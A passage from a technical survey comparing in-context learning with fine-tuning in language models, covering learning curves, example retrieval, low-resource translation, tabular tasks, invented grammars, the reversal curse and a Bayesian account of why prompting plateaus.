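The results on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, are harder to interpret. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, gave five models of 3 to 9 billion weights up to 15 examples. On MNLI, Gemma 2 9B stayed close to 81% throughout, about ten points below the 91% that fine-tuned DeBERTa-Large reaches. The model may have failed to use the examples, or 15 examples may contain too little information. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on MNLI, 100 examples gave 60% and 1,000 gave 86%,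 so fine-tuning also needed far more than 15 to get past 81%.

Phi-4-mini, another model in the study, did very badly on MNLI with one to five examples. With one example, it defaulted to one label. With 15 examples, it scored 80.7%, level with Gemma. An experimenter who stopped at five examples would have concluded that examples harm this model.

Such reversals are common enough to make short curves unreliable. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), two examples raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.34 but lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.27 on the same task, though the larger model partly recovered with more examples. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B was the best of the tested models on MNLI with four examples and the worst with 128. Performance on tasks with long, open-ended answers tended to keep improving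 over the same range.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a much more typical curve on simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. With prompting, accuracy rose from 42.4% with one example to 77.7% with four and 89.3% with 16, but only to 89.6% with 32. LoRA was still improving at 32 examples. Thirty-two word pairs fill a tiny part of any modern context window, so a lack of space didn't cause the plateau. It may have occurred because the model already knew the vocabulary and needed the examples only to identify the task.

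### Languages the model barely knows

Translation into a rare language is a good test of longer prompts because the model has a lot to learn. Lu and colleagues chose ten languages with very little training text, including Efik, Ibibio and Oro from Nigeria. They drew examples from a pool of 1,012 sentence pairs and tested on 997 other sentences.

Their main measure is chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the characters and words it shares with a reference translation. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score over the ten languages, with examples chosen either at random or by BM25, the word-matching retriever that Bertsch and colleagues used.

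| Examples in the prompt | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

When examples were chosen at random, each doubling of their number added about 0.9 points between 5 and 50 examples, 1.2 between 50 and 250, and 0.8 between 250 and 1,000. On a logarithmic axis this is close to a straight line, with at most a slight bend at the end. The curve stops at 1,000 because there were no more sentence pairs to add.

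Some languages gained most from the first example, and others from later ones. Tamazight uses the Tifinagh script, but without examples Gemini wrote it in Latin letters. One example corrected the script and raised the score by 24.6 points, and the next 999 added 11.0. Oro already uses Latin letters, so the first example added only 4.1 points, but the next 999 added 25.2. The model can pick up the right script from one example but needs hundreds to learn vocabulary and grammar.

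A low overlap score can also hide that a translation is useless. A native speaker of Oro rated Gemini's translations of one sentence 0 out of 100 when the prompt had one or ten examples, although the text looked fluent. The translation became adequate only with 100 or more examples. One sentence is limited evidence, but it suggests that with few examples, overlap scores may reflect the model imitating how a language looks before it can translate.

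Salim and colleagues found a much earlier plateau with Javanese and Sundanese. They tested two open models of 7 and 8 billion weights, and most of the improvement came in the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of a million-token window. This is probably partly because the models were smaller than Gemini, and it may also be because the examples came from a different collection than the test sentences. Lu and colleagues used test sentences from Wikipedia, and results kept improving as they added examples from Wikipedia but levelled off or got worse with examples from the Bible. So results can also plateau because the examples contain little more that helps with the kind of text being tested.

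### What retrieval saves

In the translation experiments, 50 retrieved examples did as well as 250 random ones, and 250 retrieved examples came within half a point of 1,000 random ones. Lu and colleagues describe this as better data efficiency. A prompt with a fifth as many examples certainly takes much less compute to process.

But retrieval does not save any labelling, because BM25 searched all 1,012 labelled sentence pairs to find its 50. Random choice scored 40.2 with about a quarter as many labelled pairs as retrieval used to score 40.3. The two methods had to converge at 1,000 examples, since both prompts then contained nearly the entire pool.

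Retrieval allowed a larger reduction in prompt length on Banking77, but retrieving more examples lowered accuracy. When Upasani and colleagues retrieved the most similar message for each label, 77 examples in all, the 8B model scored 83.4%, slightly higher than with 5,390 random messages. When they retrieved 70 per label, accuracy fell to 67.4%. They attribute the drop to redundancy in the extra messages.

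Redundancy alone doesn't explain it well. Choosing 70 messages per label at random did even worse, yet 5,390 random messages without the per-label quota scored 82.3%. Balancing the labels seems unlikely to lower the score by 15 points. If the balanced prompts listed the messages label by label, their order could be responsible, since sorting by label lowered the score on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points in experiments by Bertsch and colleagues.

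Choosing examples by their similarity to the question works poorly when the examples are worked solutions. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the most similar examples with the least similar ones, averaging over five models. The most similar examples did better on Banking77, but on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories they did worse than both the least similar examples and unselected ones. Two geometry problems can share most of their words and still need different methods, so a solution to one may mislead the model on the other.

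Zou and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *AdapShot* (2026), found that models coped with prompts of 64,000 tokens on tasks where a few similar examples are enough. On tasks that required using all the examples together, some models were getting worse at 16,000 tokens. This suggests that a model can often find a relevant example in a long prompt even when it can't combine hundreds of examples into a rule.

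### LoRA on the same sentence pairs

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, with LoRA. One version trained on all 1,012 sentence pairs and another on 250 of them. They then tested each version with and without retrieved examples in the prompt. These are the chrF++ scores for translation into Efik:

| Model | No examples | 5 | 25 | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
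| Gemma, not fine-tuned | 19.8 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| Gemma, LoRA on 250 pairs | 24.1 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 28.9 | 29.4 |
| Gemma, LoRA on 1,012 pairs | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, not fine-tuned | 31.3 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 35.4 |

Prompting with 25 retrieved examples beat LoRA with no examples in the prompt, 28.4 to 27.3. The comparison is reasonably fair because the retriever and the full LoRA run had access to the same 1,012 pairs. Many people would expect fine-tuning to be ahead with that many labels.

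The prompted model had nearly stopped improving by 50 examples, while LoRA gained 3.2 points when its training data grew from 250 pairs to 1,012. At that rate, LoRA would need about 2,400 pairs to match prompting's score of 29.3. Prompting would probably also improve with a larger pool of examples to search, so the break-even point could be higher.

Adding examples to the prompt of the fully fine-tuned model raised its score from 27.3 to 30.1, even though the examples came from the data it had trained on. LoRA added 7.5 points with no examples in the prompt but only 0.8 with 250. The pattern was much the same on Ibibio. This kind of fine-tuning therefore helps someone who needs short prompts much more than someone who already uses long ones.

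Gemini 2.5 Flash with five examples scored 33.5, well ahead of every version of Gemma. On Ibibio, Gemini with five examples about matched the fine-tuned Gemma's best result (28.7 against 28.8), and beat it with ten or more. Changing the model had a greater effect than changing the method, as in the comparisons between large and small models.

### Other learners given the same rows

The clearest cases of language models failing to use their examples involve tables of numbers, because many other methods can learn from the same rows. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on classification tasks from finance, biology, healthcare and other fields, with 8 to 512 labelled rows in each prompt. It compared them with a random forest trained on the same number of rows and with TabICL, a model built to read labelled rows as context. A random forest combines many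 decision trees.

| Labelled rows | o3-mini | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B after extra training | Random forest | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.0% | 57.8% | 51.8% | 58.4% | 59.1% | 57.4% |
| 32 | 59.0% | 60.2% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| 128 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 72.0% | 74.3% | 76.0% |
| 512 | 58.8% | 62.5% | 60.1% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 80.9% |

After 32 rows, the two OpenAI models barely improved, while the random forest gained almost ten points. The additional rows therefore contained a lot of information that the language models did not use.

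The extra training closed most of the accuracy gap between Qwen2.5-7B and the random forest. Dong and colleagues generated about three million artificial tables by randomly linking columns, so that each was a function of others plus noise, and turning one column into a label. The model saw up to 1,024 labelled rows of a table and had to label 50 more. During a warm-up stage, they kept only the test rows that a random forest classified correctly, which gave the model easier targets. They used rank-8 LoRA and trained on none of the test tasks. After training, the model's accuracy rose steadily with every increase in the number of labelled rows it was shown.

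This is strong evidence that the plateau came from how Qwen had been trained and not from a limit of prompting itself, because only the weights changed while the architecture and prompts stayed the same. The gap between the specially trained model and the general models may be larger than it would be in practice. The prompts left out column names, rescaled every number to an integer between 0 and 999, and asked for 50 answers at once. The specially trained model had been trained on exactly this format. Without column names or the original values, a general model could not use what it had learned about, say, blood pressure.

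Newer general models improve somewhat with more rows. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna with as many labelled rows as would fit, between 30 and 681 depending on the table. Its macro-F1 rose from 62.5 without examples to 69.3 with them. Llama-3.3-70B started lower and gained more, rising from 44.0 to 60.7. But TabPFN v2, another model made for tables, scored 69.3 with only 64 rows and 76.4 with as many as fit. In *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a successor to TabICL, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Qwen3.5 models kept up with the specialised model at 8 rows but fell behind from 16 onwards. Recent general models still get less from many rows than specialised ones do, although the gap seems smaller than in the table above.

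Training also affects how models use text examples. *LiFT* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning the same 14-billion-weight Qwen model for tasks that involve a person's posts over time. On Reddit posts unlike the training data, one version's macro-F1 fell from 0.17 with one example to about 0.07 with five to nine. The other's rose from 0.26 with no examples to 0.38 or 0.39.

### Copying frequencies from a list

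Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, set models a different task, which was to generate new records that resemble those in a given table. They measured how well each column's frequencies matched the original using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the share of original records with value x, and Q(x) is the share of generated ones. A distance of 0 means identical frequencies, and 1 means no overlap.

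With ten example records, Qwen2.5-7B's average distance on numerical columns fell from 0.44–0.55 to about 0.2. Columns with many categories were much harder. After 100 examples, every column with 12 or more possible values still had a distance of at least 0.21. For five such columns, with 12 to 16 values each, a program that copied the frequencies in 100 random records would average a distance of 0.12 to 0.14, while the two models tested had distances of 0.21 to 0.58. The models did worse than simple counting would have, so the information in the examples was not what limited them.

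"Lock-in" is a strong word for this, because the models were still improving. On a table of credit-card transactions, Qwen's average distance for categorical columns fell from 0.61 with 10 examples to 0.48 with 50 and 0.38 with 100, and more examples may well have reduced it further. The prompt also gave summary statistics for the numerical columns but no frequencies for most categorical ones, which could explain some of the difference between the two kinds of column.

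LoRA reduced Qwen's average categorical distance to between 0.03 and 0.07, 4.5 to 5.8 times lower than prompting achieved with 100 records. But LoRA trained on a tenth of each table, or 1,116 to 129,668 records. Pelusi and colleagues chose this comparison because users face this choice when a table is too big for a prompt. The comparison doesn't show which method would do better if both used 100 records.

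### Worked solutions and the cost of length

Worked solutions take up far more tokens than labelled messages. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, a geometry solution was about 30 times as long as a Banking77 example, and 128 geometry solutions took up roughly 100,000 tokens.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, mostly kept improving as more solutions were added to the prompt. Qwen3-14B's score on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, and its chains of thought became 24% shorter. Its score had not levelled off by the time its context window was nearly full. Non-reasoning models gave erratic results, and Llama 3.3 70B got worse at maths as the number of solutions grew.

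In a test by Upasani and colleagues on GPQA Diamond, the same Llama model stopped improving after about four worked solutions and then declined. Even 32 solutions took up only 14,700 tokens, about a ninth of the context window. The model also had room to improve, as it answered only about half of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice version of GPQA. It apparently could not use the extra solutions. However, GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the standard error is about 3.5 points and a small decline could be chance.

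To test whether the chain of thought is what lets the model benefit from more solutions in the prompt, Chung and colleagues switched it off in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on geometry with 128 solutions dropped from 73.1% to 65.8%. Thinking therefore helps with a long prompt, but it helps on maths anyway. They would need to run the same comparison with 16 solutions to show that the benefit of adding more depends on thinking.

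They also found that the order of worked solutions matters more as their number grows, whereas the order of classification examples matters less. A single run with a hundred worked solutions is therefore weak evidence of either a gain or a plateau.

Lengthening a prompt can also reduce accuracy, regardless of what the examples contain. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) tested this by padding prompts in two different ways. Accuracy rose at first, but with more padding of either kind it fell below the level the model had reached with no examples. The paper concludes that length alone can cause such a fall. If so, a prompt's learning curve combines the gain from each new example with the loss from a longer prompt, and accuracy can start to fall while new examples are still informative. Fine-tuning avoids this loss because the model does not have to reread the training examples when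 it answers.

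## Artificial tasks and invented facts

A model's pretraining text may include the questions and answers from a public benchmark, a problem called contamination that careful settings can't fix. MNLI, for example, appeared in 2018, years before most of the models that researchers now test on it. Contamination can distort comparisons of methods as well as models. If a model has memorised a dataset, a few examples in the prompt might be enough to make it recall the answers, and prompting would look far more sample-efficient than it is on new material.

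A model cannot have seen the answers to an invented task during training, because they did not exist before the experiment. The experimenter also knows the exact rule behind the answers and can generate as many new examples as needed. But nobody needs these tasks solved, so the results may not carry over to tasks that matter.

### Strings from a made-up grammar

Ghosh and colleagues invented several small languages and measured how well 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, learned them from 1 to 1,024 example strings. In the main language, a string is a sequence of 15 or 24 blocks of digits. The blocks are of three kinds (31 or 123, 65 or 645, and 87 or 987) and come in groups of three, one of each kind. Further rules limit which groups can follow one another. The grammar allows about 34 billion strings.

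Ghosh and colleagues set three conditions for a fair comparison, and argue that earlier studies missed at least one of them:

1. The task must have a precise definition that doesn't depend on how a model interprets an instruction. Here the models see only strings, with no instructions at all.
2. Both methods must get the same data, and each must run at its best settings.
3. The score must mean the same thing for both methods.

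They argue that the loss on new strings, the obvious score, fails the third condition. For a new string s, the fine-tuned model's loss is −log p_θ′(s), while the prompted model's is −log p_θ(s | s₁, …, s_k). Both the weights and the text before the string differ, so a difference in loss could come from either.

This overstates the problem when both methods use the same model. If strings come from a language L, the expected loss of any predictor p is

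E[−log p(s)] = H(L) + KL(L ‖ p)

H(L) is the entropy of the language, which is the same for both methods, and the KL term measures how far the predictor is from the true distribution, so a lower loss does mean better prediction. The argument applies better to comparisons between models, whose vocabularies and pretraining differ.

Their other objection to raw loss is more convincing. As examples accumulate, the loss also falls on strings that break the rules slightly. Suppose one learner has a loss per token of 0.90 on valid strings and 0.91 on these near misses, while another has 0.95 and 1.05. The first predicts valid strings better, but the second is better at telling them from near misses.

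Ghosh and colleagues therefore test whether a model can separate the two. They turn valid strings into near misses by adding, deleting or replacing a single digit. Some of these edits leave a valid string (deleting the 9 from 987 gives 87), so a program checks that each near miss really breaks the grammar. The score is the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the probability that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random invalid one:

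AUC = P(loss(valid) < loss(invalid))

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every valid string has a lower loss than every near miss. By about 512 examples, fine-tuning had brought every model above 0.99. Prompting varied much more:

| Model family | Fine-tuning, average over 1 to 1,024 examples | Prompting, up to 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
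| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns cover different numbers of examples, so the table can't show which method is better. The fine-tuning scores are close together partly because their averages include large training sets, where every model does well. When Ghosh and colleagues compared the methods on the same number of examples, fine-tuning was ahead in most models of around 7 billion weights, and its lead grew with more examples. Prompting stayed close to fine-tuning in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Newer or larger models were not reliably better at learning from a prompt; Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral's 7B model beat its 12B one.

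The median best stopping point was 7.5 epochs for Llama-2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama-3, so training every model for the same few epochs would have handicapped some families far more than others.

### Where prompting stopped improving

Ghosh and colleagues also looked for the point where more examples stop helping a prompted model. They compared its loss on new strings with its loss on strings already in the prompt, which should be easier because the model can copy them. In most models the two losses met before the context window was full. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had room for 1,536 strings, about 77,000 tokens, but their losses stopped falling and then rose as the prompt neared that length.

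The losses may meet because the model has learned the language. That may be roughly true of Qwen-2.5-7B, whose prompted score was close to its fine-tuned one. It can't be true of Llama-3.1-8B, because fine-tuning on the same strings did clearly better. The extra strings still contained useful information that the prompted model failed to use.

Changing the symbols affected prompting more than changing the grammar did. When the researchers kept the rules but replaced the digits with tokens that are rare in pretraining text, prompted Qwen-2.5-7B did worst of all, while fine-tuning was much less affected. So an invented task rules out memorised answers, but pretraining still influences the result through the symbols.

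For the out-of-distribution test, they changed one to five rules of the grammar, for instance by turning the block 123 into 132, and measured how well models that had learned the original language recognised valid strings of the changed one. Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change.

It isn't clear that a good learner should succeed here. Almost every string of the changed language is invalid in the original one, so a model that had learned the original perfectly could reasonably reject those strings. HANS, the test that Mosbach and colleagues used, changes the inputs but keeps the rule, which is closer to what worries developers. The tie on artificial strings is therefore weak evidence about out-of-distribution performance in general.

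On MNLI, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning both on the kinds of text the examples came from and on other kinds. Qwen-2.5-7B did much better than the other models with either method, and Ghosh and colleagues suspect contamination. They may be right, but Qwen models were also among the best at learning the made-up strings from a prompt, where contamination is impossible, so they might just be better learners.

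The study used only full fine-tuning, on models without instruction tuning, with one learning rate per model family. It predicts that models above 13 billion weights would do better with prompting, but argues that fine-tuning would also improve and stay ahead. That argument fails with hundreds of examples, because fine-tuning already scores above 0.99 and has almost no room to improve.

### A rule about two numbers

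The gap between the methods can disappear when the rule is simpler. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, with each pair labelled "Baz" or "Rud". If the pairs are plotted as points on a grid, a straight line at an angle chosen by the experimenter separates the two labels. At 45 degrees the label depends on which number is larger, and at 0 or 90 degrees it depends on only one of the numbers.

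Both methods got the same examples, up to 200 per label, and the researchers tested each method on all 10,000 possible pairs. Accuracy rose at a similar speed with both and reached a similar level. Yet Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of this model, was one of the worst at learning the made-up grammar from a prompt. A likely reason is that pretraining text contains many number comparisons and nothing like the grammar.

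The mistakes support this. When the true line was at 30 or 60 degrees, the prompted model's answers followed a line closer to 45, as if it were partly judging which number was larger. It also tended to give a pair the same label as an example that shared one of its numbers. The fine-tuned model also did better at the easy angles, but its answers shifted less towards 45 degrees. So two methods can have the same learning curve and still fail on different inputs.

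The order of examples caused a more serious problem for prompting. When the labels strictly alternated, the model continued the pattern, so it gave every new pair the same label, whatever the numbers were. This happened in all ten sets of examples. Someone trying to write a balanced prompt could easily alternate the labels. Patterns that took longer to repeat, such as one that repeated every eight labels, had little or no effect.

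Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, for different inputs. After fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers fell into two clusters, one per label, and much of the difference between inputs with the same label disappeared. With prompting, each input kept a more distinct pattern. LoRA reduced the clustering but didn't remove it. The clustering accompanied good performance, so it may be part of how the fine-tuned model solves the task. It could make the model less useful for other questions about the same inputs, but the researchers did not test this.

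Some newer and larger models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion weights, had different learning curves, and several needed more examples than Llama-3-8B. The equal speed is therefore a result for one model on an easy rule. The other models also had the bias towards comparing the two numbers.

### Hidden shortcuts and one epoch of training

In 2024, prompting seemed to have a clear advantage on a different kind of rule. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) used problems that are tedious to solve directly but share a hidden shortcut. In the arithmetic problems, one bracket always equals zero, so the solver can ignore whatever it multiplies. In another task, the model must work out whether city A is connected to city Z, and there is a short route among many irrelevant connections.

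They fine-tuned seven models on 1,600 problems per task, or put up to 32 problems in the prompt. Prompting won 24 of the 28 comparisons, and all four of fine-tuning's wins were on arithmetic. These are the results for Qwen1.5-7B:

| Task | No examples | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 78.0% | 89.3% | 67.9% |
| Output of code | 57.6% | 72.0% | 86.8% |
| Connected cities | 48.0% | 78.8% | 98.0% |
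| True-or-false logic | 71.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |

Fine-tuning on 1,600 examples may have lost to 32 examples in context because the training run went badly. Yin and colleagues trained for only one epoch, which is 200 steps with batches of eight, and Ghosh and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt the result. On the logic task, fine-tuning made Qwen1.5-7B worse than it was with no examples, and worse than guessing, which looks more like a failed run than a limit of fine-tuning.

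Yin and colleagues checked whether more training would help. For Qwen1.5-1.8B, loss and average accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps. However, the learning rate fell towards zero over the run, so the curves would have flattened anyway. The curves also don't show the effect of repeated passes over the data, and Llama-3 needed dozens of epochs on the made-up grammar.

Fine-tuning lost its large lead when the test expressions came from outside the training range. The fine-tuned 1.8B model's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 89.9% to 32.1%, and the prompted model's fell from 63.4% to 34.5%, which left prompting only 2.4 percentage points ahead.

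### Facts and the reversal curse

In all these tasks, a model has to work out a rule from many examples. The results look very different when developers use fine-tuning to give a model new facts, such as the contents of a company's documents.

A model fine-tuned on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually answer "Who did Plato teach?" but often can't answer "Who taught Aristotle?" Berglund and colleagues described this failure, called the reversal curse, in a 2024 paper. People often summarise it by saying that the model learns "A is B" but not "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that this wording can mislead, because swapping the two terms doesn't always give a true statement. The correct reverse of "dogs are a type of mammal" is "mammals include dogs", not "mammals are a type of dog". A fair test therefore has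 to ask for the correct inverse relation.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on such questions by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts or putting the facts in its prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents, because the model did worse with longer prompts.

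Their first test used Berglund and colleagues' dataset of 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities in the test, the training data always put the name before the description. The model was given a description and had to pick the right name from four candidates. It was almost always right with all the data in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

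The fine-tuned model's accuracy was near zero, much worse than the 25% that guessing would give, because it preferred certain other celebrities' names whatever the question was. Those names had come after the celebrities' descriptions in the training data. The test therefore exaggerates the failure a little, since a model that had learned nothing would have scored higher.

The other tests used nonsense words, so that nothing the model already knew could help:

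- **Comparisons.** The model learned a hundred statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples, and then had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting did better, but by less than with the celebrities.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning scored above chance, and prompting scored much higher.
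- **A whole system of facts.** The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Prompting had a moderate lead overall. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, both methods struggled with questions about it.

Fine-tuning got some reversals right in the system of facts, probably because other statements pointed to the same answer. A model that has learned that eagles have wings has some evidence that they are birds, even if it never saw that sentence. Prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some questions, including the syllogisms, when the model was a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash with 8 billion weights. Prompting also became much less accurate on the celebrity reversals when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names with made-up words.

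### Adding the missing inferences to the training data

Since the model can draw these inferences when the facts are in its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had it write them down and then trained on them:

1. Give the model one sentence at a time, and ask for rephrasings and for statements that follow from it. The instructions include examples of reversals.
2. Put the whole training set in the prompt, pick one document, and ask for everything that follows from it together with the rest.
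3. Add all this text to the original data, and fine-tune on the result without any facts in the prompt.

On the celebrity reversals, this method raised fine-tuning's performance from near zero to about the level of prompting. On the system of facts, fine-tuning with this method often did better than prompting. The method adds no outside information, but it uses a lot of extra computation before training.

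*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) found much the same with other models and more natural material. The researchers wrote 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and to answer one of its questions, a model must work out that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights answered the questions well when the news item was in the prompt, but poorly after fine-tuning on it.

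The results depended heavily on what the model wrote about the news. Training on paraphrases hardly helped, so the trouble with plain fine-tuning is not simply that the model sees too few wordings of the fact. The best method was to have the model write questions about an item, answer them with the item in its prompt, and then train on the questions and answers alone. On the maths and coding items, this worked nearly as well as prompting for the larger models.

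Park and colleagues also found that this benefit almost disappeared if the news item came before the question and answer in the same training text. The model could read the answer from the earlier text, so it made few errors and training changed its weights little. Lampinen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why, with their augmented data, training on separate sentences worked better than training on whole documents.

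The gain is smaller on ordinary passages. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) tested how well a model could answer questions about Wikipedia passages that were no longer in its prompt. After training on the passages alone, the model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Adding implications written by GPT-4.1 to the training data raised this to 46.3%. Using implications from a smaller model, which had learned what to write through reinforcement learning, raised it to 47.0%.

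### Later attempts to close the gap

Two of the same researchers and a colleague later tested whether the benefit of the extra training data extends to other facts. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), they fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate systems of invented facts, but added written-out inferences for only one. On the other, the model did no better than with plain fine-tuning. It had learned the inferences it was shown, but had not become better at drawing new ones from its weights. Even in the system with added inferences, the gain on reversals probably came from inferences that matched the test questions exactly.

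Training the model to think before answering worked better. The researchers first fine-tuned it on a few sample chains of thought, written by another model, that recalled relevant facts and combined them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On syllogisms, the trained model did about as well as prompting, and the skill carried over to the second system of facts.

Strict reversals, where no other fact leads to the answer, remained hard. The model's best strategy was to list the celebrities it could recall, state each one's description, and check whether it matched the question. This uses each fact in the direction the model learned it, so no fact has to be reversed. But the model often checked wrongly or never listed the right name, and prompting still performed much better. The dataset had only 120 names, and going through every name would hardly be practical with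 a hundred thousand.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, changed the starting weights instead. Let c be a passage and q a question about it. They looked for weights θ such that a single gradient step on the passage has the same effect as putting it in the prompt:

p_θ′(· | q) ≈ p(· | c, q), where θ′ = θ − η∇L(c, θ)

Here η is the learning rate and L(c, θ) is the model's loss on the passage. Finding such weights took between 5,000 and about 344,000 training examples, depending on the task, but afterwards the model could learn a new passage in one step. With the passage in the prompt, Llama 3.2 1B answered 87.7% of questions about Wikipedia passages correctly. It answered 47.3% correctly after an ordinary gradient step and 58.6% after a step from the specially trained weights. A version that used LoRA for the step reached 72.0%.

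Answers to reversed questions also improved substantially, though less than answers to questions that kept the original order. The reversal curse therefore depends on the weights that training starts from and is not a fixed limit of learning by gradient descent. Ordinary pretraining evidently doesn't produce suitable starting weights.

### Why rules and facts have different winners

Fine-tuning on "Plato taught Aristotle" makes "Aristotle" more probable after "Plato taught". The reversed question needs "Plato" to become more probable after "Who taught Aristotle?" In principle, Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

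p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / p(B)

But a language model doesn't calculate one from the other. Its weights produce each prediction separately, and training on one direction does little to improve the other. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can look it up starting from either name.

Labelled examples of a rule avoid this problem because they train the model on the task it will later perform. For the bank, that task is labelling messages. A thousand labelled messages all provide evidence about the same 77 categories, and fine-tuning can combine that evidence. By contrast, none of the 3,600 celebrity examples trains the model to name a celebrity in the test from a description, and repeating them doesn't change that.

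Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, describe this as a difference between explicit information, which the training task uses directly, and latent information, which the explicit information only implies. They trained small models from scratch on 20,000 facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them. The models could reverse a fact in their prompt and could recall those 200 facts in the original direction, but they almost never answered the reversed questions about them correctly. So the models had learned the rule for reversing but couldn't apply it to a fact stored in their weights.

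Both patterns also appear in the earlier study by Lampinen and colleagues. Besides facts, they taught Gemini an invented procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions, in which 5ˣ becomes x⁵ and "sin" becomes "meep". Prompting generally scored higher with few examples but did not improve as more were added, while fine-tuning kept improving. The same usually happens on real tasks, where Bornschein and colleagues found that fine-tuning, alone or in a hybrid, often overtook prompting with only 10 to 100 examples. Lampinen and colleagues scored answers by their overlap with the correct expression, so a prompted model could do fairly well by copying the format. Their fine-tuning also benefited from a separate validation set, which is not counted in k.

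A bank could therefore reasonably fine-tune a model to sort its messages but put its refund policy in the prompt. If the policy is too long, retrieval can supply the relevant part. In the *Latent learning* experiments, models with retrieval correctly answered most of the reversed questions that models without it got wrong. Their retriever always included a relevant document, which a real one would not always do. The models also had to learn to use facts in their context. When the training data contained no documents that showed a fact together with its reversal, accuracy on the reversed questions was only about 12%, even with the right document in the context.

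## Theory of why prompting levels off and fine-tuning keeps improving

When labelled examples illustrate a rule, prompting often improves quickly and then levels off as examples are added, while fine-tuning tends to keep improving. One explanation is that a prompted model learns from examples in a way that pretraining has already fixed, which limits how much extra examples can help, whereas fine-tuning can change how the model learns. Parts of this explanation have been proved, but only for ideal predictors or simplified networks, so applying them to a real language model takes further assumptions.

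### Examples as evidence about the task

Pretraining text mixes many kinds of task, such as translations, questions with answers, and reviews with star ratings. A model predicts this text better if it can tell which kind it is reading. According to the Bayesian account of ICL, the model also uses the examples in a prompt to infer which task it faces. It starts with a prior, a probability for each task it might face, and each example shifts those probabilities towards the tasks that fit the example. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first version of this account, in 2022.

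Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain why training should lead to this behaviour. Suppose a network trains on many sequences, each from a randomly drawn task τ, and its loss is the negative log-probability of each next token. Unless a predictor is told τ, its average loss can't be lower than that of

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, τ) × p(τ | context)

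The sum runs over the tasks, and p(τ | context) is the posterior probability of task τ given the text so far. A network that is flexible enough and trained to completion will therefore make the predictions this formula gives, and adapt to a new task without changing its weights. Real language models only approximate these conditions.

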